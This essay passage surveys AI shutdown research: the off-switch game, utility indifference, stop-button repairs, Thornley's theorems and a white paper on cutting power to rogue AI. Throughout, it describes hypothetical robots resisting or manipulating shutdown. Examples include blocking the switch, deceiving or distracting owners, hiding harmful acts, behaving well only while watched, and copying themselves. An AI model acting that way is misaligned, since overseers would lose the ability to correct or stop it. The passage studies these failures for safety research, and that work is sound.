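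When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C). Here π′ is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U. The second is what it would lose if it were overruled equally often but at random, regardless of U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

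The extreme case in the original paper is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Russell used a similar example after the TED talk, when the host, Chris Anderson, asked whether one could hardwire a law that the machine complies whenever a human tries to switch it off. Russell answered, "Absolutely not", and asked whether parents would want their five-year-old to be able to switch off the car while it was driving. He said the machine needs to understand how sensible the person is and should be less willing to let a random or malicious person switch it off.

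Russell's remedy relies on the machine to judge the person at the switch, and the machine can be wrong. Conitzer points out that the remedy also relies on people to judge well whether to shut the machine down, and then to do so. They may be tempted to keep it running because it is useful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty about what people want matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty than that makes the robot more willing to defer but less useful, so designers can't solve the off-switch problem by making it as uncertain as possible. The loss in usefulness is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

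### More than one decision

The game ends after one decision, so a robot that is switched off loses no later opportunities. With further rounds, it would lose everything it could still have learned and done. The post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies the single decision as one of the assumptions the result depends on. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping with them. Corrigibility means tolerating or assisting correction and shutdown by the people in charge.

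In the café case, let the robot's future service be worth F to its owner, and suppose that pressing the switch ends that service for good. If she presses it whenever pushing in would embarrass her, deferring is worth 0.8 × (10 + F), while acting at once is worth 4 + F. The robot therefore stops deferring when F exceeds 20. But in that case pressing the switch is a mistake, because a rational owner would count the robot's future service and put up with the embarrassment. Extra rounds don't refute the theorem, but they make it harder for the owner to be rational, since she has to weigh the robot's whole future each time she considers pressing the switch.

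### A robot that knows more than its owner

A rational owner may still lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, open *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) with the line about fetching coffee, then drop the earlier assumption that humans know everything the AI knows. They prove that the AI may have a reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational. In the café, suppose the robot has learned that pushing in is worth +10, while its owner thinks +10 and −20 are equally likely. She expects −5, so she would press the switch. Unless the robot can convince her that pushing in is worthwhile, it serves her better by disabling the switch first.

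The AI can always defer to a fully informed, rational human, and it never needs to defer if it is fully informed. Garber and colleagues found that telling the human more, or the AI less, does not always make the AI more willing to defer, even though these two cases suggest it would. Their result complicates the original proposal because people worry most about shutdown when a machine knows far more than they do.

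The philosopher Sven Neth raises a broader objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). He begins with an example from *Human Compatible*, in which a robot must decide whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. The robot thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. Neth then makes the robot more confident by shifting the range to between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 on average and asking 40.5, so the robot does better by booking without asking if the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2 percent.

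A noisy microphone could cause such errors, and so could lying or self-deception, which are harder to fix. At an error rate of 2 percent, deferring is worth about 39.7. A robot that could hear the answer without having to obey it would get 40, because it would book the hotel whatever its owner said. Neth uses this to separate learning from deferring, since his robot would never refuse free information but may refuse to be bound by the owner's answer.

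He also doubts that every AI agent would value learning. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent that allows for any chance that it will update its beliefs incorrectly can rationally turn down free evidence.

One reply is that a robot should sometimes ignore a person who is probably mistaken, as the toddler example shows. Neth grants that this looks acceptable if the robot started with reasonable beliefs about human preferences. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify those preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs is presumably just as hard. I think this is Neth's best point, and it weakens Russell's claim to have a proof more than the broader idea. A robot that usually defers is much safer than one that never does, although, as Neth says, a single failure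 could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

### A robot that has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. If it has other sources of information, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. In the café, it could block the switch and study its owner until it knew whether she would be grateful or mortified. If it learned the truth, this plan would be worth 8, as much as deferring to an owner who never makes mistakes and more than deferring to one who does.

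The LessWrong entry *updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach. A robot that defers to people because they know something it doesn't has a reason to extract that knowledge from them. Once it has the knowledge, it no longer has a reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now so that it can later act on what it learns.

This does no harm if the robot ends up with the right idea of what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which the idea is wrong. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It is unsure which color that is, so people hope it will let them switch it off. Instead it asks them their favorite color, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

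Russell replied in the same post that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every better hypothesis a probability of zero. He added that if the AI's final idea of human preferences were only 0.1 percent off, people would probably still do far better with it than on their own. He treated watching and waiting as just another action. He saw no problem with it if it is guaranteed to be harmless, and said that otherwise the robot has a reason to ask permission first.

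Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to learn anything useful, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to end up far from human values. He thinks even a perfect rule would produce a machine that doesn't accept correction, though it wouldn't need any.

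The post's author identified the central question as whether the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want. Anderson had asked Russell a version of this question at TED, when he wanted to know what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance. Russell said that the robot would "only become more certain as it becomes more correct". That is a reasonable design goal, but whether a robot would meet it is the point in dispute.

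Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a small programming mistake can make a robot certain but wrong. His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Because both values exceed 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and ignores an instruction to shut down. The human loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, which is enough to make the game a loss for the human on average. More evidence doesn't help, because the robot misinterprets it.

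Carey then hardwires the robot to obey the shutdown instruction. The human can now get an expected value of 0.9, but the benefit disappears if the robot can find a way to avoid the instruction. This is close to the rule that Russell rejected at TED. The toddler example is a good reason to be careful about who can reach the switch, but a weaker reason to let the car decide whether to obey an adult, since the car's judgment may be what has failed.

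*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a human's preferences, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. The most concrete progress is in learning what a person wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for games in which an AI must work out a person's goal while helping them. It worked in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, but this is still a much narrower problem than learning human preferences in general.

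Clark, who argues that human override hinders nearly any goal, calls the uncertain robot the strongest available reply to his own paper. He accepts that a machine with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people has a reason to preserve their ability to correct it. The objections from Neth, Yudkowsky and Carey are all about whether a real machine would meet those two conditions.

### Goals that reverse the coffee argument

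Russell changes what the robot knows about its goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead suggest building AIs with a single, fixed final goal of being shut down, and making shutdown available once they have done something useful. Suppose the owner promises to switch the coffee robot off when it returns with the cup. The robot then fetches the coffee in order to be switched off, and blocking the switch would defeat its purpose. Conitzer also considers giving such a machine useful work as a secondary goal, which it pursues only if it can't shut itself down.

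Goldstein and Robinson think that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below some threshold. They also argue that it avoids a problem with other modest goals. A machine whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to make more or check its work. A machine that has shut down can't do this. A machine whose goal is to shut down also can't easily believe by mistake that it has succeeded, because if it is still thinking, it can tell that it is still on.

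If a robot wants its owner to switch it off, bad behavior may be the quickest way to make that happen. Waiting in line for coffee could take ten minutes, while throwing someone else's at the wall could take ten seconds. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehavior less effective, perhaps by responding to it with a slow shutdown that first leaves the machine too little computing power to cause trouble. They also think it is safer to learn from the failures of a machine that wants to stop than from those of one that wants to continue. That may be true when the failure is as minor as thrown coffee, but it is less reassuring when a machine can do serious damage before anyone responds.

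The exact goal matters too. A robot that learns to value pressing the button may disconnect it so it can keep pressing it. One that wants only a temporary shutdown may first set up defenses against anyone who might permanently disable it while it is off. Conitzer worries about a machine that shuts itself down by blowing up the world, or that first creates other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a subtler failure, in which training leads an agent to value the steps toward shutdown for their own sake, so it may stay on to keep taking them.

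Conitzer also doubts that people would stick to the plan. If a machine shut itself down because it had become too capable, its developers might restart it and make it harder for the machine to shut itself down again. He presents the idea as a possible failsafe alongside other safety methods and warns against false confidence in it.

Even if giving a machine the goal of shutting down worked as intended, it would reverse only some of the convergent goals on Bostrom's list. Goldstein and Robinson concede that such a machine may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without it the machine would be less likely to shut down. Its owner could switch it off at any time but might have trouble giving it the goal of fetching coffee instead.

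## The stop-button videos and the repairs they try

An obvious way to fix the coffee-fetching robot is to reward it for being switched off. Robert Miles, a science communicator who specializes in AI safety, examined several repairs of this kind, none of which works, in *AI "stop button" problem* (Miles, 2017). The YouTube channel Computerphile released the 20-minute video on 3 March 2017, and Boing Boing (2017) shared it six days later.

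The robot in the video has general intelligence and a stop button, and its owner asks it for a cup of tea. A baby is in its way. Nobody has told the robot that babies matter, so it is about to crush the baby when the owner runs to press the button. The robot fends her off, for the same reason as the coffee robot. Miles retold the story on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), with a vase in place of the baby. He compared the robot with AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. AlphaGo can reason only about the board, so it can do nothing about people turning it off. A robot that can reason about the kitchen and the people in it can foresee and counter an attempt to switch it off, much as AlphaGo foresees and counters an opponent's move.

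### What the button is worth

In the simplest repair, the designer gives the robot points for being switched off. If being switched off earns fewer points than making tea, the robot still tries to stop anyone from pressing the button. If it earns as many or more, the robot presses the button itself straight away, because that is quicker and easier than making tea.

Suppose the tea is worth 10 points and the robot succeeds nine times in ten if nobody stops it, so an uninterrupted errand is worth 9 points on average. There is an even chance that its owner will press the button. The robot loses 1 point in time and trouble if it blocks her, and 0.1 points if it presses the button itself.

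| Points for being switched off | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button itself | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 8 | −0.1 | Block |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4.9 | Block |
| 8 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.9 | Leave alone |
| 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 9.9 | Press |

The rule in the video is slightly too strict, since the robot leaves the button alone at any value between 7 and 9.2, where neither kind of interference would raise its score. This range depends on the robot being clumsy. If blocking loses it only 0.1 points, the range shrinks to between 8.8 and 9.2, and a robot whose designer chose 8 will try to block the button.

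The right value for the button also changes during the errand. If the robot finds the kettle broken and its chance of making tea drops to 50 percent, an 8-point button becomes worth more than trying to make the tea, and the robot presses it. All this assumes that a press ends the errand. If it only paused the robot, as one viewer supposed in the forum thread *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, the robot would have much less reason to prevent a press.

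The designer might next let only people press the button. A robot that gets 10 points from a press and 9 from making tea then has a reason to get its owner to press it. It could ask her, trick her or frighten her, and heading for the baby would probably work. If a press is worth less than the tea, the robot has a reason to keep her from pressing the button, for instance by hiding whatever would alarm her.

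Another repair is to hide the button from the robot. This works for a machine with a narrow enough view of the world, such as a program that knows only a board game. A robot with general intelligence can infer that its makers probably gave it an off-switch, as people do with most dangerous machines. If it has a 1 percent chance of working this out each day, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so within a hundred days. Its owner may not notice when it does. In the podcast version, a smarter robot behaves well while someone can turn it off, and knocks over the vase once nobody can.

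### Why balancing the rewards isn't enough

These failures appear in a more exact form in work published two years before the video. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term. Besides tolerating correction, a corrigible agent in their sense must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. They then asked whether anyone could write a goal that makes an agent behave properly toward a single shutdown button. They required the goal to:

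1. give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent a press;
3. give it no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it;
4. lead it to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise leave it pursuing its normal goal.

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It pursues its normal goal if they haven't and a separate shutdown goal if they have. They proved that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if shutdown is worth too little to it, or more likely if shutdown is worth too much.

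Their proof puts the threshold for blocking at v − nχ/δ, where v is the agent's utility if it blocks the button and finishes its task, n is the chance of no press if it behaves normally, χ is the utility it loses by blocking, and δ is how much blocking raises the chance of no press. The tea robot has v = 8, n = 0.5, χ = 1 and δ = 0.5, which gives 7, the lower end of the safe range above. Soares and colleagues also note that the value of shutdown must be balanced more exactly as the agent loses less utility by manipulation. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that all of this follows directly from maximizing expected utility and doesn't depend on exotic ideas about agents.

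The natural response is to keep adjusting the value of shutdown so that it always equals what the agent expects from carrying on. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had proposed a technique of this kind, called utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its ordinary shutdown payoff plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

U_N measures success at the normal goal, U_S measures success at the shutdown goal, and a is the action the agent has just taken. If the tea has an expected value of 9 and shutdown by itself is worth 2, the correction is 7, which makes both outcomes worth 9. If the kettle breaks and the tea's expected value falls to 5, the correction falls to 3.

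An agent built this way shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. This prevents the failures in the table, but Soares and colleagues found that indifference causes other problems.

An indifferent agent has no incentive to make sure shutdown works. One example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It won't spend any time making the machines obey the shutdown command. Even if machines that keep running score very badly under the shutdown goal, the correction offsets the agent's loss. Similarly, a tea robot that built itself a motorized trolley would have no reason to connect the trolley to the stop button.

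The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. This has an odd result, which Soares and colleagues illustrate with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm and expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, even though heads is no more likely than before. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that its programmers would press the button.

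It also matters when the compensation is calculated. Carey examined a version that gives the agent the number of points it expects once it has reached a situation where someone can press the button. If the tea robot expects 9 points in an empty kitchen but only 6 with its owner standing by the kettle, the compensation is 6, so the robot still has a reason to avoid her.

Designers could add penalties for actions such as deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues rejected this because the agent would still have a reason to look for harmful actions that the penalties don't cover. They compared it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an agent with no incentive to do such things in the first place, but admitted that they didn't know how to build one. Even defining shutdown is hard when an agent is in the middle of a job, since machinery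 that stops suddenly can endanger people nearby.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, wrote that no algorithm yet met all the criteria, although a variant called causal indifference gives an agent reason to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid building agents that ignore them. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* meets four of the five criteria whatever the agent's goal, and an extension addresses the one about building other agents.

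### Thornley's theorems

The tea robot could be a special case, because it adds up points and maximizes the total. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved similar results from much weaker assumptions. One is the theorem, mentioned with the coffee calculation, that an agent will try to prevent or cause a press depending on which outcome it prefers. The agent must meet six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
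- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't care about shifts in probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It thinks at least one step ahead about what it would do next.
- It doesn't care, as such, whether it has tampered with the button.

A designer could avoid the theorem's conclusion by building an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley proved that a useful agent can rarely lack a preference. He imagines an agent that discovers from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. That gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer and can compare every pair, it can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has something to gain by influencing the button.

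Thornley's remaining theorem is about what an agent will give up to prevent shutdown. If an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and gains nothing from staying on without discovering anything, it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. This patience is part of what makes an agent useful, so designers can't remove it without losing some of that usefulness.

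Thornley doubts that designers could be confident of breaking the last of the six conditions by training the agent to dislike tampering, even though that condition looks like the easiest to break. An agent punished for standing in front of the button might learn only not to stand there, and could still mislead people, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. Its aversion to tampering might also be strong enough in training but too weak when it had much more to gain. Letting only people press the button has the same problem, because it blocks one method but leaves the agent with a reason to try another.

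Thornley (2025) proposes removing the comparison between being on and being off by training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. The tea robot would prefer ten minutes with tea to ten minutes without, but would have no preference between a ten-minute errand and one that its owner cut short after a minute. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of longer and shorter lives when choosing. Blocking the button would then use up time and gain the robot nothing. Thorstad objects that this kind of solution imposes a high "safety tax", meaning that it makes the agent perform worse. He describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in simple grid puzzles to be equally likely to bring about each available length of life.

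### The dog that drops it

Thorstad also thinks that Thornley's theorem about preventing and causing presses shows less than it seems to. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up "something unmentionable" on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than leave it, but given that it has been told to drop it, it would rather do so. Thorstad calls the first preference unconditional and the second conditional. He argues that the theorem covers only unconditional preferences, and so describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down.

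He therefore adds a step to the model in which a person may ask for a shutdown before the agent decides how to treat the button. The request is evidence that carrying on could go badly wrong, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may now prefer to be off. The request also becomes part of what has happened, so an agent that cares about people's wishes will distinguish tampering after someone has asked it to stop from tampering when no one has. Such an agent no longer meets Thornley's condition that it not care whether it has tampered.

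This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast about AI systems in general, but it doesn't help with the tea robot, which takes a request only as a sign that the button is more likely to be pressed. Thorstad accepts that his argument wouldn't cover an agent with little concern for human preferences, but says that those who expect such agents have to defend that assumption. Thornley's case that perfect alignment is difficult doesn't defend it, because an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without being indifferent to catastrophe. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but will not eat him.

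The dog example has a weakness, because some dogs learn to swallow quickly or to carry their find out of earshot. An agent can likewise be disposed to obey every request it receives while preferring not to receive any. Suppose the tea robot loses 20 points for ignoring a request to stop. It will stop when asked, but it can also send its owner to answer the front door and collect its 9 points without being interrupted. Thorstad's own definition of the problem requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests, and a conditional preference for obeying them doesn't guarantee this. The agent also needs a reason to want to hear the request. Thorstad's point about evidence provides one for an agent that already cares how things turn out for people, so it supports his case better than the dog does.

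*Absolutist AI* (2023) describes a related design, in which the agent prefers that nobody press the button but has an absolute duty not to interfere and another duty to comply. Designers then don't have to balance the value of the button against the value of the tea. They must instead state the duties precisely and train them in reliably, which is difficult because an agent that wants the button unpressed has a motive to look for loopholes. For example, if the duty covered only the button, the robot could still keep its owner from pressing it by sending them to the door.

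### The second video

Miles returned to the subject in August 2017 with Computerphile's *Stop Button Solution?*. Its description calls cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, "a promising solution" to "seemingly insurmountable issues". The lesson is quite different from that of the March video, which could easily lead a viewer to conclude that no intelligent machine will tolerate a stop button. The August video presents the same solution as the second half of Russell's TED talk, a robot that is still learning what its owner wants.

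The question mark in the title is justified, because the approach may not work beyond simple cases. Carey and Everitt say it meets all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in some toy problems, but Soares and colleagues had already argued in 2015 that uncertainty about the goal wouldn't be enough. They imagined an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Although it is uncertain about the facts, it has no uncertainty about the rule it uses to learn from them, which its programmers got wrong.

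In the 2021 podcast, Miles described a related weakness. A system trained on examples of what people like and dislike can fail on cases unlike those examples. He gave the example of an image classifier that was 60 percent confident a picture showed a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern that people can't see, it was 99 percent confident the picture showed a gibbon. A tea robot with a similar flaw could be very confident that its owner wouldn't mind something the owner would object to.

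### Tea and coffee compared

Russell's line gives a memorable reason for resisting shutdown, but on its own it suggests that the incentive is always to stay on. Miles's story shows that the incentive can go either way, depending on which outcome scores higher. In one scene, the robot switches itself off without making any tea. Goldstein and Robinson later proposed building machines with shutdown as their goal. Miles also answers the likely objection that a competent engineer would just reward the robot for stopping, by showing that each patch gives the robot something new to exploit. On the podcast, he said that someone who protected the 20 things they cared about most would probably see the 21st destroyed.

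The repairs in the video all keep a robot that maximizes a fixed score, and change either the score or what the robot can do and know. Their failure is good evidence against that design, but much weaker evidence against other designs. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization, as a design based on absolute duties does.

Neither the coffee line nor the video settles whether a real robot would win the struggle over the button. In the post *Can't we just unplug it?*, a writer describes answering that question with practical reasons why systems become hard to shut down, rather than with the off-switch argument he credits to Miles.

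Miles also has reservations about his example. "Let's ditch the tea example because I don't like it", he said on the podcast, and he switched to one in which a company tells an AI to maximize the money in its bank account. He thinks any specific example will "seem silly", and that a real AI would probably behave differently from the one in the example. He said nothing in the real world behaves exactly like a utility maximizer.

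Most later explainers still have the robot get someone a drink. Warner (2023) used a coffee robot in a Gresham College lecture to illustrate why some people worry about AI, and set the story in an office without a coffee machine. *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, an unsigned draft named after the video, makes the same argument as Miles and includes Russell's line in a footnote. It adds a comparison with a parent who doesn't care about living for its own sake but would still resist being killed, because the child would lose a protector.

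In a video podcast introduced by Wilbin, the AI researcher Max Harms argues that training rewards AI models for persisting and for not being shut down, whatever goal the developers have in mind. If so, a model could acquire the tendency directly, without working out that it can't make tea while switched off. Harms would make deferring to human control the robot's only goal, and it would make tea because someone had asked. The repairs in Miles's video instead start with the goal of making tea and then add a button.

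## What the coffee robot does and does not say against "just unplug it"

The repairs in the videos try to take away the robot's reason for blocking its switch. People who say "just unplug it" may not care about its reasons, because they expect to win any struggle over the plug. Their reply can contain up to four claims:

1. The machine would have no reason to resist.
2. People would have the means to stop it.
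3. They would notice in time that it needed stopping.
4. They would choose to stop it.

Russell's coffee story is an argument against only the first claim. The other three matter even when the machine doesn't resist being switched off. For example, a toaster has no goals, but it can burn down a house while everyone is asleep.

LeCun has denied that anyone would build a drive to survive into an AI. He also told the BBC that even a highly advanced AI would run "on a data center somewhere with an off switch", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. The coffee robot is a good answer to his claim about drives, but it doesn't address his point about the off switch.

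### From a reason to an ability

The calculation for a single errand assumed that the robot's attempt to block the switch always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s, and that a failed attempt leaves the switch as it was. The expected gain from trying is then s × p(1 − q) − c, where p is the risk of shutdown, q is the chance that a replacement brings the coffee, and c is the loss from making the attempt, measured in cups of coffee. With a 10 percent risk of shutdown, no replacement and a loss of a hundredth of a cup, the robot tries only if its chance of success is above 10 percent.

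So a robot that is less able to disable its off-switch also has less reason to try. This supports the "just unplug it" objection, because a well-protected switch makes an attempt less attractive to the robot and less likely to work.

It helps much less with the robot that brings a cup every morning, which would gain almost 92 cups by blocking its switch. Even a 1 percent chance of success is worth nearly a cup. If people switch the robot off for good after any failed attempt, it also risks the 8.3 cups it can expect with the switch working, so it needs a chance of about 8 percent before trying makes sense. Below that, it leaves the switch alone and appears well behaved. Its owner can't tell from its behavior whether it values something more than coffee or merely has poor odds, in which case it might try to block the switch if the odds improve.

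### Whether the machine has already thought of it

Russell has a separate premise for people who expect to succeed in switching the machine off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, he calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He had already argued that a superintelligent machine would think of that possibility, and he now adds that it will have acted in advance to prevent it. He writes that people can no more just switch it off than they can beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares.

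A machine doesn't need superintelligence to think of the possibility that someone will unplug it. Any language model trained on Russell's article has already been exposed to the idea. Preventing the unplugging is much harder. Like a prisoner who has thought about the lock for years, a machine may understand the problem and still be unable to solve it, because success depends on its position as well as its intelligence.

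The AlphaGo comparison shows what is wrong with the word "just". Putting stones on the right squares would win the game, but "put stones on the right squares" is useless advice because the right squares depend on how a stronger player replies. "Switch it off" may likewise describe a result that people have no way of reaching.

But players in an even game of Go have the same kind of stones, follow the same rules and see the whole board. People start with advantages over the machine, because they own the building and the power supply, and they can inspect the machine, copy it and restart it. These advantages are like a handicap in Go, where the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board and wins if given enough of them. AlphaGo itself was always easy to unplug, because its moves on the board couldn't affect its power supply.

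In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argues that physical attacks can stop a machine however intelligent it is. In effect, he is saying that people start with a very large advantage. He is right that intelligence alone can't protect a machine, since no amount of thinking keeps a server running without electricity. But his argument assumes that people know where the machine is, that they are free to attack it, and that no copy is running somewhere else. It also assumes that people keep their advantage. They give some of it away whenever they let a machine use the internet, spend money or run other systems, and they do this because it makes the machine more useful.

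Russell's conclusion also depends on what "superintelligent" means. If it means better than people at everything that matters in a contest over the switch, the conclusion is true almost by definition, though it's uncertain whether anyone will build such a machine before people learn to protect the switch. If it means better only at reasoning, the conclusion doesn't follow. Russell says that switching the machine off won't work "for the simple reason" that it will have foreseen this, but foreseeing the attempt doesn't guarantee being able to stop it. His premise is sounder as advice to designers, who shouldn't rely on a capable machine overlooking its off-switch.

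A machine could also be neither helpless nor unbeatable. The post *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* accepts that if AI abilities grow very fast, the first rogue system able to threaten humanity would probably leave no chance of serious opposition. If they grow unevenly, people may face dangerous systems with weaknesses they can exploit. Such a machine could foresee its own shutdown but be unable to prevent it, so the outcome could depend on the off-switch.

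### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry once asked Oliver Sourbut, a writer on AI safety, whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In reply he described six properties that make any system hard to stop:

- Speed. The system gains power or does damage faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility. People don't see how powerful it has become, or that its effects are harmful.
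- Redundancy. It has no single part whose failure would stop it.
- Dependence. Stopping it would damage other things that people value.
- Defense. It has some protection against people who try to stop it, which can be as ordinary as a law or good public relations.
- Expansion. It grows or multiplies, which leaves people with more to stop.

Most of these obstacles to shutdown don't require a machine that resists. A wildfire can spread faster than people can contain it, and an endemic disease can be too widespread to eliminate easily. Engineers add redundancy because they regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw, and they plan for someone cutting the power, whether by accident or deliberately. People also copy software because they find it useful, so a system can spread without copying itself.

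Suppose a café chain has used coffee robots for five years. It has let its baristas go, and it runs the ordering software in three data centers so that a fault in one won't close the shops. Although no robot has interfered with its off-switch, turning them all off would now mean shutting down the software in three data centers instead of pulling one plug, and every café would have to close.

Sourbut expected dependence to cause the first practical difficulties, and he thought emotional dependence might matter as much as economic dependence. People who see an AI system as a friend or partner may oppose anyone who wants to turn it off, even if the system does nothing to encourage them.

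His list hardly overlaps with the coffee story. Speed and imperceptibility might keep people from noticing in time. Redundancy, defense and expansion leave them fewer ways to shut the machine down, and dependence makes them reluctant to try. The coffee story adds a reason for the machine to acquire these properties too. In the chain of cafés, the company supplied most of them for ordinary commercial reasons.

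### Cutting the power

The most literal version of the objection is that the authorities could cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper published in October, finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully. The paper treats a power cut as the last resort because it is the least precise and most costly response.

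| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
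| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Network providers and exchanges | There are many private parties to reach, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system has computers abroad |

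The most obvious obstacle to unplugging an AI system is backup power. In two recent events, data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supplies, as intended. The right building may also be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

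Legal action would delay a shutdown more than either obstacle. If a firm won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and they call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

They illustrate the problem with a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the running system. Over several weeks, the system gains access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer, the firm and the data center's landlord each control part of the arrangement, but none has both the knowledge and the power to stop the system.

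The white paper deliberately considers a moderately dangerous system, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization. Its finding is therefore about how quickly officials could act, and with what legal authority, while people are still arguing over how serious the danger is. It doesn't show that a determined government could never switch off a building, though the paper concedes that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. The paper doesn't cover international coordination or controls on the model itself.

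A power cut becomes necessary only when the earlier steps of the ladder have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways for this to happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has compromised the safeguards, or nobody can agree quickly enough that the situation calls for a shutdown. A capable system could bring about several of these together by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so the ladder may be less reassuring than it looks. If each of the four had a one-in-ten chance, all of them would coincide once in 10,000 cases if they were independent, but could coincide as often as once in ten if one cause produced them all.

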